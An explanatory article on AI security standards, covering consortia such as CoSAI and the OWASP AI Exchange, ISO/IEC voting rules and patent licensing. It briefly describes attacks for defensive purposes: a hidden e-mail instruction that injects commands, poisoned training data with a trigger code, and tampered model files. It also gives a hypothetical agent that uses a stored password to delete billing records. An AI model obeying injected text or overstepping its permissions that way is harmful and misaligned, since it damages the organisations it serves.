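# Industry consortia and royalty-free standards for AI security

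## What AI security standards are, and what "open" and "royalty-free" mean

AI security standards are documents that set out how to protect artificial intelligence systems from attack, theft, tampering and misuse of their access. Some offer a few pages of advice, while others specify every field of a file format. They cover the system and the infrastructure around it, but mostly not what a chatbot may say to its users.

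Governments and universities write some AI security standards, but much of the practical material comes from consortia. A consortium is a group of organisations that agree to develop specifications or guidance together, outside formal standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most consortia in this field describe their work as open, and many also describe it as royalty-free. The terms differ, because a firm may be able to read and copy an open document freely and still owe royalties for doing what it requires.

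There is little doubt that such documents are in demand. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and concluded that the gap between the adoption of AI and readiness to secure it is still widening. It recommends several foundations for security, including technical standards that give a measurable baseline. Some of the authors work for firms that sell security testing or tools for monitoring AI agents, as the paper discloses, so they have a stake in its conclusions, but the threats themselves are familiar.

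### What the standards protect against

Data poisoning is the corruption of the data a model learns from. For example, someone might publish hundreds of web pages of sample code with the same subtle flaw, hoping that a coding assistant trained on the web will reproduce the flaw in its users' software.

Prompt injection happens later, while the model is in use. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, an e-mail might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. An AI assistant asked to summarise the e-mail may comply, because language models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from other text.

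Model theft usually means stealing a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that makes one model different from another. Weights are stored in files, so an intruder with an administrator's password could copy them in a few hours, even if a laboratory spent months of computing to produce them.

Many firms download a model rather than train one, which exposes them to tampered files. An attacker who gains access to a public repository can replace a popular model with a file of the same name and size that runs a hidden program when someone loads it.

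The last threat is that an AI agent exceeds its permissions, which can happen without an outside attacker. An AI agent is a system that acts through other software, for instance by editing files or placing orders. For example, a firm might ask an agent to tidy up a customer list, and the agent might find a stored password, use it to enter the billing system, and delete records that nobody meant it to touch. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance among all the work they considered. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first.

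### Guidance, specifications, control lists and certification

The word "standard" commonly covers several kinds of document, which differ in how anyone could check them. One precaution, making sure that a model file is the one its developer released, can illustrate the differences.

Guidance advises on threats and defences without setting testable requirements. A guide might explain how attackers swap files and recommend that firms confirm a file's origin before they load it. Two firms could correctly follow that advice in different ways. A specification sets requirements precise enough to test a product against. For this problem, it would define the format of a digital signature (a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce), the algorithm for computing it, and the cases in which a checking program must reject the file. If two rival companies each write a program that meets the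 specification, both programs will accept and reject the same files.

A control list is a numbered catalogue of measures that apply to an organisation rather than a product. One entry might require the organisation to verify the signature of every model before deployment. A manager or an auditor can mark each entry as met or not. A certification scheme adds rules for this checking, such as who may audit, what evidence counts and how long a certificate lasts. The checking is generally called conformity assessment, whether the firm does it itself or hires an outside auditor.

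### Consortia and formal standards bodies

Any organisation that accepts a consortium's conditions can usually join. Some consortia charge an annual fee and require a signed agreement, while others let volunteers join by contributing useful work to the project's code repository. Votes may belong to companies or to individuals, and each consortium's charter sets out who can vote on what. The Coalition for Secure AI, which brings together large technology companies, is one such consortium. A consortium's publications have no legal force of their own, but they matter if developers use them or a customer writes them into a contract.

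A formal standards body is an organisation that states or laws recognise as an issuer of standards. Worldwide the main ones are ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Europe has CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In ISO and IEC the members are countries, each with one National Body, such as the British Standards Institution. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), known as the Directives, a National Body chooses for each committee whether to be a P-member, which takes an active part and must vote, or an O-member, which observes and may comment. A company has no vote. It can put forward experts through its National Body and try to shape the national position. (ETSI is different in that companies join it directly.)

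An International Standard ordinarily begins with a working group of experts, who draft the text. The committee then comments on it until the chair judges that there is consensus, which under the Directives requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues but not unanimity. Every National Body, including those outside the committee, then has 12 weeks to vote on the text, now called the enquiry draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions are not counted, nor are negative votes without technical reasons. If only 30 P-members vote, 20 votes in favour would meet the first condition, but the ten against would break the second, so the draft needs 23. If the committee then makes technical changes, a final draft normally goes to a further vote with the same thresholds.

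ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives International Standards a special status, which makes them a natural reference for governments that write technical rules. European law goes further by presuming that firms that follow harmonised standards conform with the relevant EU law.

### Reading, copying and using

The term "open standard" has no agreed definition. The definition that ITU's telecommunication arm endorsed in 2005 lets patent holders charge for techniques needed to implement a standard. The first version of the European Interoperability Framework, the EU's guidance on government computer systems, however, required any patents on those techniques to be irrevocably available without royalties.

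Distinguishing three rights clears up much of the confusion: the right to read a standard's text, the right to copy and adapt it, and the right to use the patented techniques the standard requires.

Permission to read a document does not include permission to copy it. Anyone can download the ISO/IEC Directives, for example, but ISO and IEC permit copying and printing them only to prepare ISO and IEC documents. The standards developed under the Directives are usually for sale, and ISO, IEC or both own the copyright.

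Copyright covers copying and adapting a standard's text, and consortia in AI security mostly rely on a few ready-made licences for this. With CC0, a legal tool from the organisation Creative Commons, authors give up their copyright as far as the law allows, and anyone may reuse the text without naming them. CC BY 4.0, from the same organisation, permits copying, adaptation and sale if the user credits the source. The legal text of each expressly excludes patent rights, so a patent holder can still charge everyone who implements a specification whose text is in the public domain under CC0.

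The Apache License 2.0, designed for software, goes somewhat further. Besides the copyright permission, each contributor grants a free patent licence for their contributions, and a user who sues over patents in the work loses the patent licence. But the grant comes only from contributors and covers the work they released. A company that writes its own program from the published description, without using the released code, cannot be sure that the licence protects it.

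All of this depends on the project having the necessary rights. An engineer's employer may own what the engineer writes, so many projects ask for a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a contract in which a contributor grants the rights the project needs to publish and pass on its work. A CLA may cover both copyright and patents, or only copyright.

### Essential patents and the promises about them

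Copyright protects a particular text or program, while a patent protects a technique however it is described. Inventing the technique independently is generally no defence against a claim of patent infringement. An essential patent is one that anyone implementing a specification would unavoidably infringe. For example, if a specification for signing models requires a certain method of computing the signature, a patent on that method is essential. The patent is not essential if the specification also allows an unpatented method.

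Patents therefore matter much more for specifications than for guidance. Advice to check training data, for example, can be followed in so many ways that hardly any patent could block them all. Users of guidance mainly need to look at the copyright licence.

Holders of essential patents can make several kinds of promise. The traditional one is to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, which permit a royalty. (ISO and IEC write "reasonable and non-discriminatory", with much the same meaning.) The promise doesn't set the royalty, so the parties negotiate it or, failing that, go to court. The argument for allowing royalties is that they pay for research. Leonardo Chiariglione, the founder of the Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which has written most of ISO's digital video standards, credits them with financing successive generations of video compression. He warned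 that companies would stop investing in new techniques if all they got in return was thanks. He also acknowledges that the system can go wrong. For HEVC, a video standard that MPEG approved in 2013, he counted about 45 patent holders. Roughly a third had published their licences. The rest had joined one of three patent pools, which each license many patents together, and one pool had not published its terms. A manufacturer could therefore be promised reasonable terms on every patent and still not know the total royalty.

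A specification is royalty-free if people can use it without paying the holders of essential patents. The text itself may not be free to read or copy. Patent holders can grant a royalty-free licence, which may still carry conditions and which the user may have to request. They can also make a non-assertion covenant, a promise not to enforce essential patents against people who implement the specification. Because the covenant is a one-sided promise to all implementers, they ordinarily don't have to sign or request anything, which suits volunteers and small firms. Licences and covenants commonly lapse for anyone who sues others over the same specification. They bind only the patent holders who made them, so they don't bind a company that never joined the consortium.

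ISO, IEC and ITU share one set of rules on the matter. ISO's governing council approved the common patent policy in March 2006, and the forms and guidelines that go with it followed in February 2007. When a participant discloses that a draft may involve a patent, the text of the policy, which ITU publishes, allows for three situations:

1. The patent holder is willing to negotiate licences free of charge, without discrimination and on reasonable terms.
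2. The patent holder is willing to negotiate licences without discrimination and on reasonable terms, which may include a royalty.
3. The patent holder is willing to do neither. The standard must then not depend on the patent.

Practitioners call these Options 1, 2 and 3. The holder files a written statement on a standard form and may not add its own conditions. The bodies do not judge whether a patent is valid or whether the draft needs it, and they take no part in talks about price. Option 1 declares only that the holder is willing to negotiate a free licence, so the implementer still has to obtain one. Under ITU's declaration form, a holder who sells a patent after choosing Option 1 or 2 must write the commitment into the sale, to try to bind every later owner.

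On the same form, a holder who refuses by choosing Option 3 must identify the patents. For Options 1 and 2, that information is "desired but not required", so a company can declare that it may have patents on a standard and will want to be paid for them, without naming any.

### Internet Video Coding: a royalty-free aim that failed

The history of video compression provides an example of this. Around 2011, MPEG set out to produce a video standard that anyone could use on the internet without royalties. Chiariglione, then its chairman, wanted two tracks: free Option 1 standards of decent quality, and better ones under Option 2. The free standards would compete both with formats from outside ISO and with the Option 2 standards, which would limit what patent holders could charge for the latter. Several Chinese and Korean universities proposed the design that became Internet Video Coding. They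 built it mostly from old techniques, for which they expected no patent holder to demand payment. The design worked technically, and by Chiariglione's account it outperformed AVC, the paid standard then in wide use.

Three companies then filed blank Option 2 statements, which said that they might have patents and would license them on FRAND terms. Because the statements didn't name the patents, MPEG's engineers couldn't find and replace the techniques the companies believed they owned. Chiariglione wrote in 2018 that the standard was "practically dead".

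It made little difference to implementers whether the three companies had essential patents, because a firm that built a product on Internet Video Coding could neither rule out having to pay licence fees nor estimate them. The current ISO/IEC Directives would not have helped MPEG much either. ISO/IEC send a published standard back to its committee if licences turn out to be unavailable on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but these companies had offered those terms.

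Chiariglione had a stake in the story because the two-track plan was his own, but the policy and its form do show the weakness he describes. MPEG had an intention but no rule that obliged its members to choose Option 1. An implementer needs a binding commitment from identifiable patent holders. A consortium can require one as a condition of joining, so that a member that later changes its mind about royalties has already given up the right to charge them. No royalty-free policy can bind a company that stays outside the consortium, but a membership condition reduces the number of possible claimants, especially where the firms most likely to hold relevant patents are members. Readers can assess a consortium's claim that its specification is royalty-free by checking which companies have signed which commitments.

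### Two ways into a formal body

One of the two usual ways for consortium documents to reach ISO and IEC is through a liaison, a formal link that lets an outside organisation see a committee's drafts and submit text to it, but not vote. There are three categories of liaison. Category A is for organisations that contribute across a committee's work. They receive the documents, attend meetings and may propose new projects, and experts they nominate can lead a project. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that wish to follow the work. Category C organisations take part in a single working group but cannot lead it. A consortium that wants category A status must be a not-for-profit legal entity with members from across the world or a broad region, and two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) voting must approve it. It must also accept the ISO and IEC rules on copyright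 and patents, and it may not charge for the text it submits.

Text that a consortium submits through a liaison goes through the committee's ordinary process. The committee must treat the consortium's comments the same way as a country's, but it can rewrite, shorten or ignore what the consortium sends. ISO and IEC own the copyright in the resulting standard, including any of the consortium's text that remains in it, though the consortium can still use its original elsewhere. This loss of control may matter little for guidance, but it matters more for a specification that programmers have already built into their products, because every change the committee makes creates a second, slightly different version.

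Submitting a finished specification for a single quick vote is therefore an attractive alternative. Until October 2026 there were two procedures for this: the fast track and, in JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, the transposition of publicly available specifications (PAS). *Summary JTC1 PAS process within ISO*, from ToIP, a digital identity project at the Linux Foundation, describes PAS transposition as JTC 1's counterpart to the fast track. Only organisations that JTC 1 had recognised as submitters could use PAS transposition. One of these was the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that helps groups turn their work into standards.

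*Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023) compares a three-month PAS ballot with 24 to 36 months for the ordinary route. This somewhat overstates the time saved, because the longer figure includes drafting, which a consortium has already done before it submits. The PAS route also had a drawback. When OASIS, a consortium that publishes software and security specifications, prepared to submit its format for security advisories, its staff pointed out that the ballot would go to the whole of JTC 1 and not to the cybersecurity experts in its subcommittee SC 27. They proposed sending those experts an early copy, but OASIS would accept only small corrections and no substantive technical changes, because its members had already approved the text.

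In a circular to ISO's members, *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, Rossi (2026) announced that a single Adoption Process would replace both procedures from 5 October 2026. A document can enter the process in two ways. A committee's secretariat, a P-member or a category A liaison may propose an existing document from any source, provided the organisation that published it agrees. Alternatively, a consortium may apply to become a Recognized Submitter, a status that a committee grants by a two-thirds vote, initially for two years. Either way, the committee holds a four-week vote on whether to begin, which also requires a two-thirds majority, and the 12-week enquiry vote follows. Voting therefore takes 16 weeks, or 24 for a consortium that must first gain recognition, whereas an ordinary project has up to 36 months to reach approval.

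The abbreviation PAS is still used, confusingly, for a type of document called a Publicly Available Specification. An ISO/IEC committee can publish one when the market urgently needs it, and can adopt an outside organisation's text to do so. Approval requires an eight-week ballot and a simple majority. A PAS is not an International Standard, and it lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

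Adoption is still close to a yes-or-no decision. If the vote succeeds but the comments call for immediate technical changes, the process stops unless the consortium has agreed beforehand that the document may continue through the ordinary process. If the vote succeeds without such changes, ISO and IEC publish their edition under their own copyright and patent policies, and the consortium keeps the copyright in its original. The consortium members' patent promises still stand, but adoption by ISO or IEC adds no royalty-free promise to them. Any later revision by the consortium has to go through adoption again, so the free text and the official one may differ, at least for a time.

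## The Coalition for Secure AI: from a contribution to a standard

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a consortium of technology and security companies that publishes guidance on protecting AI systems. It is an Open Project of OASIS, the consortium that prepared its own security advisory format for a vote in JTC 1. OASIS has written rules for Open Projects that set out the steps from one engineer's suggested change to a standard that OASIS can submit to ISO. CoSAI appears to have used only the early steps, but the later ones matter because they include the point at which companies give up the right to charge for their patents.

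### Founders, scope and sponsors

OASIS (2024) announced the coalition on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal were the founding premier sponsors, the highest-paying class. The other founding sponsors were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. The sponsors complained that developers had to work from a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines.

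A new consortium could easily have made work on AI security more fragmented. Omar Santos of Cisco, who co-chairs CoSAI's governing board, said at the launch that one goal was to eliminate redundant work, and the charter lists five organisations to coordinate with, including the Cloud Security Alliance and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The Cloud Security Alliance, the AI Alliance and OWASP, a foundation whose volunteers write guidance on software security, have since joined CoSAI's technical steering committee. In May 2026 CoSAI became a charter member of MOSAIC, a new group that includes the US standards agency NIST. The headline of the announcement, Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), suggests that the field was still fragmented two years after CoSAI's launch.

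The charter covers the secure building, integration, deployment and operation of AI systems. Its examples of risks include model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and attacks that extract confidential training data. It excludes what it calls content safety, which includes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, and the use of models to write malware or phishing messages. CoSAI's scope would therefore include an attack that tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing another customer's balance, but not a chatbot that insults a customer. The boundary is less clear for misuse. "Scaled abuse prevention" is in scope, and one of CoSAI's groups plans to recommend ways to prevent abuse of public language models, which must come close to the excluded topics of malware and phishing.

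The sponsors could not later amend the project's scope to add content safety. OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) allow a project to amend its binding scope only to remove an ambiguity or to narrow it.

By September 2025 CoSAI had more than 40 partner organisations, and some of its premier sponsors had changed. OASIS's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) lists all of the six founding premier sponsors but Intel, along with five new ones: the accounting firm EY and the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Meta joined as a premier sponsor in February 2026 (CoSAI, 2026).

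A premier sponsor pays $70,000 a year. According to CoSAI's *Join Us* page, other companies pay by size:

| Employees | Annual dues |
|---|---|
| 2,000 or more | $31,500 |
| 500–1,999 | $19,000 |
| 100–499 | $12,500 |
| 10–99 | $6,300 |
| Fewer than 10 | $2,600 |

Universities, non-profit trade associations, local governments and national agencies from developing economies pay $1,300. In October 2024 OASIS's board considered phasing out the $2,600 rate, which would have moved the smallest firms up to $6,300. The minutes (OASIS, 2024) record concern about the effect on small organisations and a request for more financial data. The $2,600 rate was still listed in August 2026.

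### Who writes and who votes

The Project Governing Board makes CoSAI's formal decisions. Each sponsor may appoint one voting member, and the technical steering committee sends one voting expert. A university that pays $1,300 therefore has the same vote as a premier sponsor. According to OASIS's *Join an Open Project*, a premier sponsor gets more publicity for its higher dues and can direct up to $20,000 of them to a service of its choice, subject to the board's approval.

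The documents come from workstreams, each of which handles one area of AI security. The technical steering committee oversees the workstreams and advises the board. According to CoSAI, the committee includes sponsors' representatives and appointed members from universities, non-profit organisations and governments. It cannot officially publish anything on its own, because OASIS's Rules forbid the board to delegate the approval of releases and specifications.

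Anyone may contribute, whether or not their employer sponsors CoSAI or belongs to OASIS. Outsiders can also become maintainers, who accept or reject changes to the documents. But a volunteer might draft most of a guide and still have no vote on its release, unless the steering committee chose that volunteer as its expert.

### From a pull request to ISO

The table shows what each stage requires. "Special majority" is OASIS's term for its strictest ordinary vote.

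| Stage | Notice or review | Sponsors required on the board | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | None | None | A maintainer accepts it |
| Release | 14 days' notice to contributors | No minimum | Board consensus or simple majority |
| Project Specification Draft | 14 days' notice to contributors | Two | Board consensus or simple majority |
| Project Specification | 14 days' notice, then a ballot of at least 7 days | Two | Special majority of the board |
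| OASIS Standard | 60-day public review | Two | Special majority of the board, then a call for consent among OASIS's members |
| Submission to ISO or a similar body | 30-day comment period | Two | Special majority of the board, then OASIS's president |

Suppose an engineer at a medical software company notices that a CoSAI guide overlooks a way of attacking agents and writes two paragraphs about it. The engineer submits them in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the files in a public repository. According to OASIS's *Contributor License Agreements* page, the engineer's first pull request triggers an automatic check and a click-through agreement. In that agreement, OASIS's *Individual Contributor License Agreement (i-CLA)*, the engineer licenses the text and confirms that they have the right to do so.

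If the engineer is writing on the company's behalf, the company must also sign OASIS's *Entity Contributor License Agreement*. OASIS's guidance for contributors describes this agreement as optional, which could mislead an employee, because the Rules require OASIS to decline contributions made on a company's behalf without it. People who only comment or suggest trivial corrections need not sign anything. A maintainer then decides whether to add the two paragraphs. Even if the maintainer rejects them, nobody may delete them from the repository's history.

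A release is a version of any project product, such as a paper, a data set or a program, that the board has officially approved. It needs no minimum number of sponsors, but every later stage does. Text can skip the release stage, because the board may assemble a Project Specification Draft directly from contributions. Program code can appear in the final Project Specification only if it comes from a release.

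A Project Specification needs more preparation. It has to follow the OASIS template, and OASIS staff check it before the ballot opens. The board then votes electronically, and the proposal needs a special majority, which means at least two-thirds of the voters in favour and no more than a quarter against.

On a board of 12, that means at least eight votes in favour and at most three against. A proposal with eight votes in favour, three against and one abstention passes, but it fails if the abstaining member votes no instead.

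The definition that OASIS (2020) adopted applies both fractions to everyone entitled to vote, so seven votes in favour and none against would fail if the other five members stayed away. ISO and IEC use the same fractions but count only votes cast. If the twelve were P-members of an ISO committee, seven unopposed votes would carry the proposal. A vote of eight to three, which would pass at OASIS, would fail there because three is more than a quarter of eleven.

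Absence could become a practical problem as the board grows. On a board of 40, a specification fails if 11 members vote against it or if 14 cast no ballot. The Rules allow the board to suspend the votes of members who are repeatedly absent, until they start attending again.

To become an OASIS Standard, a Project Specification needs three Statements of Use. In each, an organisation declares in writing that it has successfully used or implemented the specification according to its conformance clauses, the passages that define what counts as compliance. The board then nominates the specification by special majority, and a public review follows. OASIS's *Request a Special Majority Vote on submitting a revised Specification* allows only non-material changes in response to comments, and the board has to approve these by another special majority. (The older name for a document at this point, Candidate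 OASIS Standard, survives in some of the procedures, but OASIS (2020) abolished it as a separate stage.)

The last approval step within OASIS is the call for consent, in which silence counts as agreement. When OASIS introduced the procedure in 2017, it said that a specification fails if 15 or more member organisations lodge valid objections. If there are fewer objections, the project can try to resolve them and call for consent again. Any organisational member of OASIS can object, including those with no connection to CoSAI.

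The board may ask to send the standard to ISO, IEC or another formal body only after that. The *Liaison Policy* gives OASIS's president 15 days to check the request, the members 30 days to comment and the president up to 15 more days to decide. If the president approves, OASIS submits the standard 15 to 45 days later, unless a member appeals to the board of directors. The policy also requires terms that prevent the two organisations' versions from diverging.

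From the notice of a draft onwards, the waiting periods add up to at least about five months, excluding the call for consent and the time it takes to find three users. Voting in ISO and IEC then takes another 16 weeks or more. The main benefit is that others can hold firms to the resulting standard. OASIS's *submission request* for its security-advisory format argued that the format's process requirements would be easier to enforce through certification and audits once it was an ISO/IEC standard.

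### When the patent promises begin

A release comes with only its repository's licence and any terms the contributors' agreements add. CoSAI uses CC BY 4.0 for documents and data and the Apache License 2.0 for source code and models. Neither licence includes a patent promise that a firm can rely on when it writes its own program from a CoSAI paper.

The contributor agreements do not close this gap. Their general licence to OASIS covers copyright. On patents, apart from whatever the repository's licence grants, they refer to the non-assertion covenant in section 15.3 of the Rules, which applies only after the board approves a Project Specification.

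From that point, every contributor promises not to enforce patents that anyone would necessarily infringe by implementing the contributor's own part of the specification. Members of the governing board make the same promise for the whole specification. Suppose IBM's engineers write one chapter of a ten-chapter specification for agents' credentials. IBM's promise would cover that chapter. If IBM also had a seat on the board, its promise would cover all ten, even if it had voted against the specification.

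These promises also cover independently written programs. But the board members' covenant protects only products that comply with all the mandatory parts of the specification, and only if the specification falls within the charter's scope. A company can suspend its covenants towards anyone who claims that the company's contribution or the project's work infringes a patent.

A board member that dislikes where a specification is going can withdraw, and the broader covenant then binds it only for drafts that the board approved more than seven days earlier. If the board approves a draft on 1 March, a company that resigns by 8 March escapes the covenant for that draft, though it is still bound by the promise it made about its own contributions. Patent lawyers therefore have a week after the board approves a draft to decide whether their company should leave.

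Sponsorship alone does not bind a company. In clarifying the Rules, OASIS (2020) confirmed that a sponsor may decline its board seat and then need not sign the entity agreement. If that sponsor also contributes nothing, it makes no patent promise. An engineer's personal signature also has limited value, because it covers only patents the engineer has the right to license, and patents on an engineer's work often belong to the employer. OASIS asks, but does not require, anyone who knows of an essential patent to disclose it. To judge whether a future CoSAI specification was royalty-free, a firm would have to check who sat on the board and who had contributed, rather than rely on the longer list of sponsors on CoSAI's website.

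### What CoSAI has published

In its two-year review, CoSAI (2026) lists papers, frameworks and guides but does not call any of them a Project Specification. This suggests that the covenant does not yet apply to them. The lack of a covenant probably matters little, since most of these documents give general advice, which patents rarely block.

The first of the four workstreams deals with the supply chain, meaning where a model comes from and who has handled it on the way. It extends SLSA, a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software, to the training of models. The aim is to let a buyer find out who trained a model, whether the process was secure and whether anyone has tampered with the file since. *Signing ML Artifacts*, from September 2025, works towards tamper-proof records of this information. (The OpenSSF's Model Signing project publishes a signature format for the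 same purpose.)

Workstream 2 advises defenders on where to spend money as attackers begin to use AI. Its planned topics include using AI to find software vulnerabilities and building red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf to expose its weaknesses. In October 2025, CoSAI published an incident response framework for organisations that have suffered an attack.

The third workstream covers governance and includes the group that maintains the Risk Map. Google contributed the map in September 2025, together with data from its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), the security principles and practices it uses for its own AI systems. The founding charter had kept SAIF separate from CoSAI and left any donation to Google's discretion. The Risk Map gives organisations a structured way to identify and analyse the risks in an AI system and choose countermeasures. It also provides a common vocabulary,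 so that a supplier and a customer who both write "model source tampering" mean the same attack.

The donation lets outsiders propose corrections to the map through CoSAI's repository. CoSAI has committed to keeping the map up to date, so it no longer depends on Google's plans alone. Cisco made a similar donation in early 2026, giving CoSAI Project CodeGuard, which builds secure programming practices into the work of AI coding agents.

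The same workstream has a group on shared responsibility, and CoSAI published a framework on the subject in May 2026. The framework covers who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong, which is easily disputed when one company trains the model, another hosts it and a third connects it to customer records.

Workstream 4, which CoSAI added after the launch, covers agents. By its first anniversary in July 2025, the coalition had published principles for secure agentic systems, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025). Its January 2026 guide covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. Such connections make prompt injection more dangerous, because an agent linked to both a company's e-mail and its payment system can follow an instruction hidden in an e-mail and send a payment.

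CoSAI's *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership* (2026) describes the guide as covering threat models, access controls and secure implementation. A web summary of CoSAI's work, *CoSAI* (2026), counts nearly 40 threats in 12 categories, but it gives the wrong year for Google's donation and may be unreliable on other details.

A March 2026 report described groups of autonomous agents already working in large companies and what securing them would require. An April paper on identity and access management addressed the problem that an agent often uses an employee's account, so the systems it enters may be unable to distinguish the agent from the employee or give the agent narrower permissions.

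### Use, and the objection that this is only advice

There is little public evidence of how many organisations follow this material. In July 2026, the agent workstream's repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site CoSAI uses, had 120 stars (users' bookmarks) and 40 forks (copies, often made to propose changes). The Risk Map's repository had 92 stars and 35 forks, and the governance workstream's had 34 and 5. These figures are low for a group whose founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but they are a poor measure of readership because they don't count a security manager who downloads a paper and rewrites the company's policy. Statements of Use would be better evidence, since organisations have to put their names to them, but OASIS requires them only when a board nominates a Project Specification as an OASIS Standard.

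A fair objection to CoSAI is that it publishes advice rather than the standards it talks about. OASIS announced Google's donation under a headline about advancing "Industry-Wide AI Security Standards", and CoSAI's charter refers to standardised frameworks and evaluation methods. A customer who wants to write CoSAI's guidance into a contract would first have to turn it into requirements that an auditor can mark as met or not.

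CoSAI has partly addressed this by keeping the path to a standard open. According to its governance page, it requires contributor agreements even for papers so that the work can advance through OASIS's stages and perhaps reach ISO. CoSAI also has a good reason to start with advice, because a document that had to pass through every stage to ISO could be out of date by the time it was approved. It already plans a second version of its MCP guidance, within about a year of the first.

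Both points are sound, but neither the signatures nor time will turn the existing papers into standards. A Statement of Use refers to conformance clauses, so a paper without any would need rewriting before three organisations could declare that they had implemented it. Under OASIS's Liaison Policy, only an OASIS Standard can be submitted to ISO, unless the board of directors makes an exception.

Rewriting a contribution as a standard would hardly be worth the trouble for most of CoSAI's subjects, such as where to invest in defences or how to respond to an incident. It would be more worthwhile for agents' credentials, which a CoSAI group is working on. Credentials are useful only if the company that issues them and the system that checks them interpret every field in the same way, and that requires a specification. Rival suppliers would also want to know that no board member could later charge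 them for using the specification.

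## The OWASP AI Exchange: free text that feeds ISO and European standards

CoSAI's work can reach ISO through OASIS's ballots and signed agreements. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security, reached formal standards committees without either. Its volunteers give up copyright in what they write. Its founder also works on an ISO/IEC standard and a European standard on the same subject, and has submitted the guide's text to both.

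The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance, programs and standards for secure software. It has more than 250 local chapters, according to *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025), in which the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, announced a partnership with the Exchange.

### Who writes the guide

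Rob van der Veer started the guide in October 2022 and renamed it the AI Exchange a year later, according to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. He is Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company that assesses software quality. The launch announcement, carried by Security-Insider, describes the Exchange as using that company's AI framework, so the guide, like CoSAI's Risk Map, grew out of one firm's material. Van der Veer leads it with Aruneesh Salhotra of Zenjin AI, who handles promotion and fundraising, and Behnaz Karimi of Accenture, who is responsible for red teaming and training.

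Anyone can propose a change on GitHub or send the leaders a suggestion. The leaders screen people who apply to become authors, and the authors have a closed discussion channel. The overview puts this group at more than 170 experts, but the contributors' page of the OWASP AI Exchange names only 83 people, from 25 countries. The page invites corrections, so some authors may be missing from it, and others may have joined but not yet written anything.

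Contributors may not advertise commercial products. They must disclose any connection with a tool or article they cite and label text they produced with substantial help from AI. The contributors' page lists five ways to take part, none of which is voting. A CoSAI sponsor can count the votes for and against a release, but a contributor to the Exchange depends on the judgement of its leaders and fellow authors.

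Sponsors fund the OWASP AI Exchange. Its sponsors' page lists one gold sponsor, Straiker, which sells security for AI applications and agents, and two silver sponsors, Casco and AI Security Academy. The benefits offered to sponsors include taking part in developing standards and regulations, although people can also contribute without paying. A Straiker employee edited the guide extensively. Readers can notice this connection, which is not evidence of bias, only because the contributors' page names employers.

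The Exchange is separate from OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which began as the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most serious security risks of large language models. The project widened its scope in early 2024, as OWASP (2025) describes, with material such as a governance checklist for security executives. By OWASP's account, it published the 2025 edition of the list in November 2024, started work on agents in December and released a guide to red teaming in January 2025. OWASP gave both projects flagship status in March 2025. The GenAI project publishes a growing collection of documents about generative AI, while the Exchange maintains a single guide to every kind of AI, including fraud detectors and rule-based systems. The Top 10 is meant to raise awareness and is deliberately incomplete. (OWASP also has a checklist for assessing AI applications, AISVS, which is closer to a control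 list than either.)

### From a threat to its controls

The OWASP AI Exchange guide now runs to 383 pages, according to the project's home page. It covers threats to the AI-specific parts of a system, such as training data and model weights, and leaves conventional parts, such as a customer database, to other guides. It groups the threats by how the attacker reaches the system.

| Kind of threat | How the attacker gets in | Examples | Some of the controls |
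|---|---|---|---|
| Input | By using the model | Prompt injection; copying a model by querying it repeatedly | Filtering of inputs and outputs; limits on the number of queries |
| Development-time | Through the training data, the engineers' systems or a supplier | Data poisoning; theft of an unfinished model | Protection of development data; checks on suppliers |
| Conventional, at runtime | By breaking into the system while it is in operation | Theft of the deployed model; reading other users' inputs | Access control; protection of the stored model |

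The guide has more than 50 controls, each with a short name in capitals, such as RATE LIMIT. Readers answer questions about their system to find out which threats apply, and each threat links to its controls. A travel agency that rents a chatbot from a large provider can skip most of the work on training data, but it should ask the provider for evidence that someone has done it.

Data poisoning shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraudulent payments. An intruder gets into the training database and adds several hundred fraudulent payments, all labelled as genuine and carrying the same odd reference code. The model learns to treat the code as a sign that a payment is genuine. Once the model is in service, the intruder sends fraudulent payments with that code, and the model lets them through. The guide treats this as a two-step attack, with one step during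 development and one through input. It classes the harm as damage to the integrity of the model's behaviour, because the model still works but gives the answer the attacker wants.

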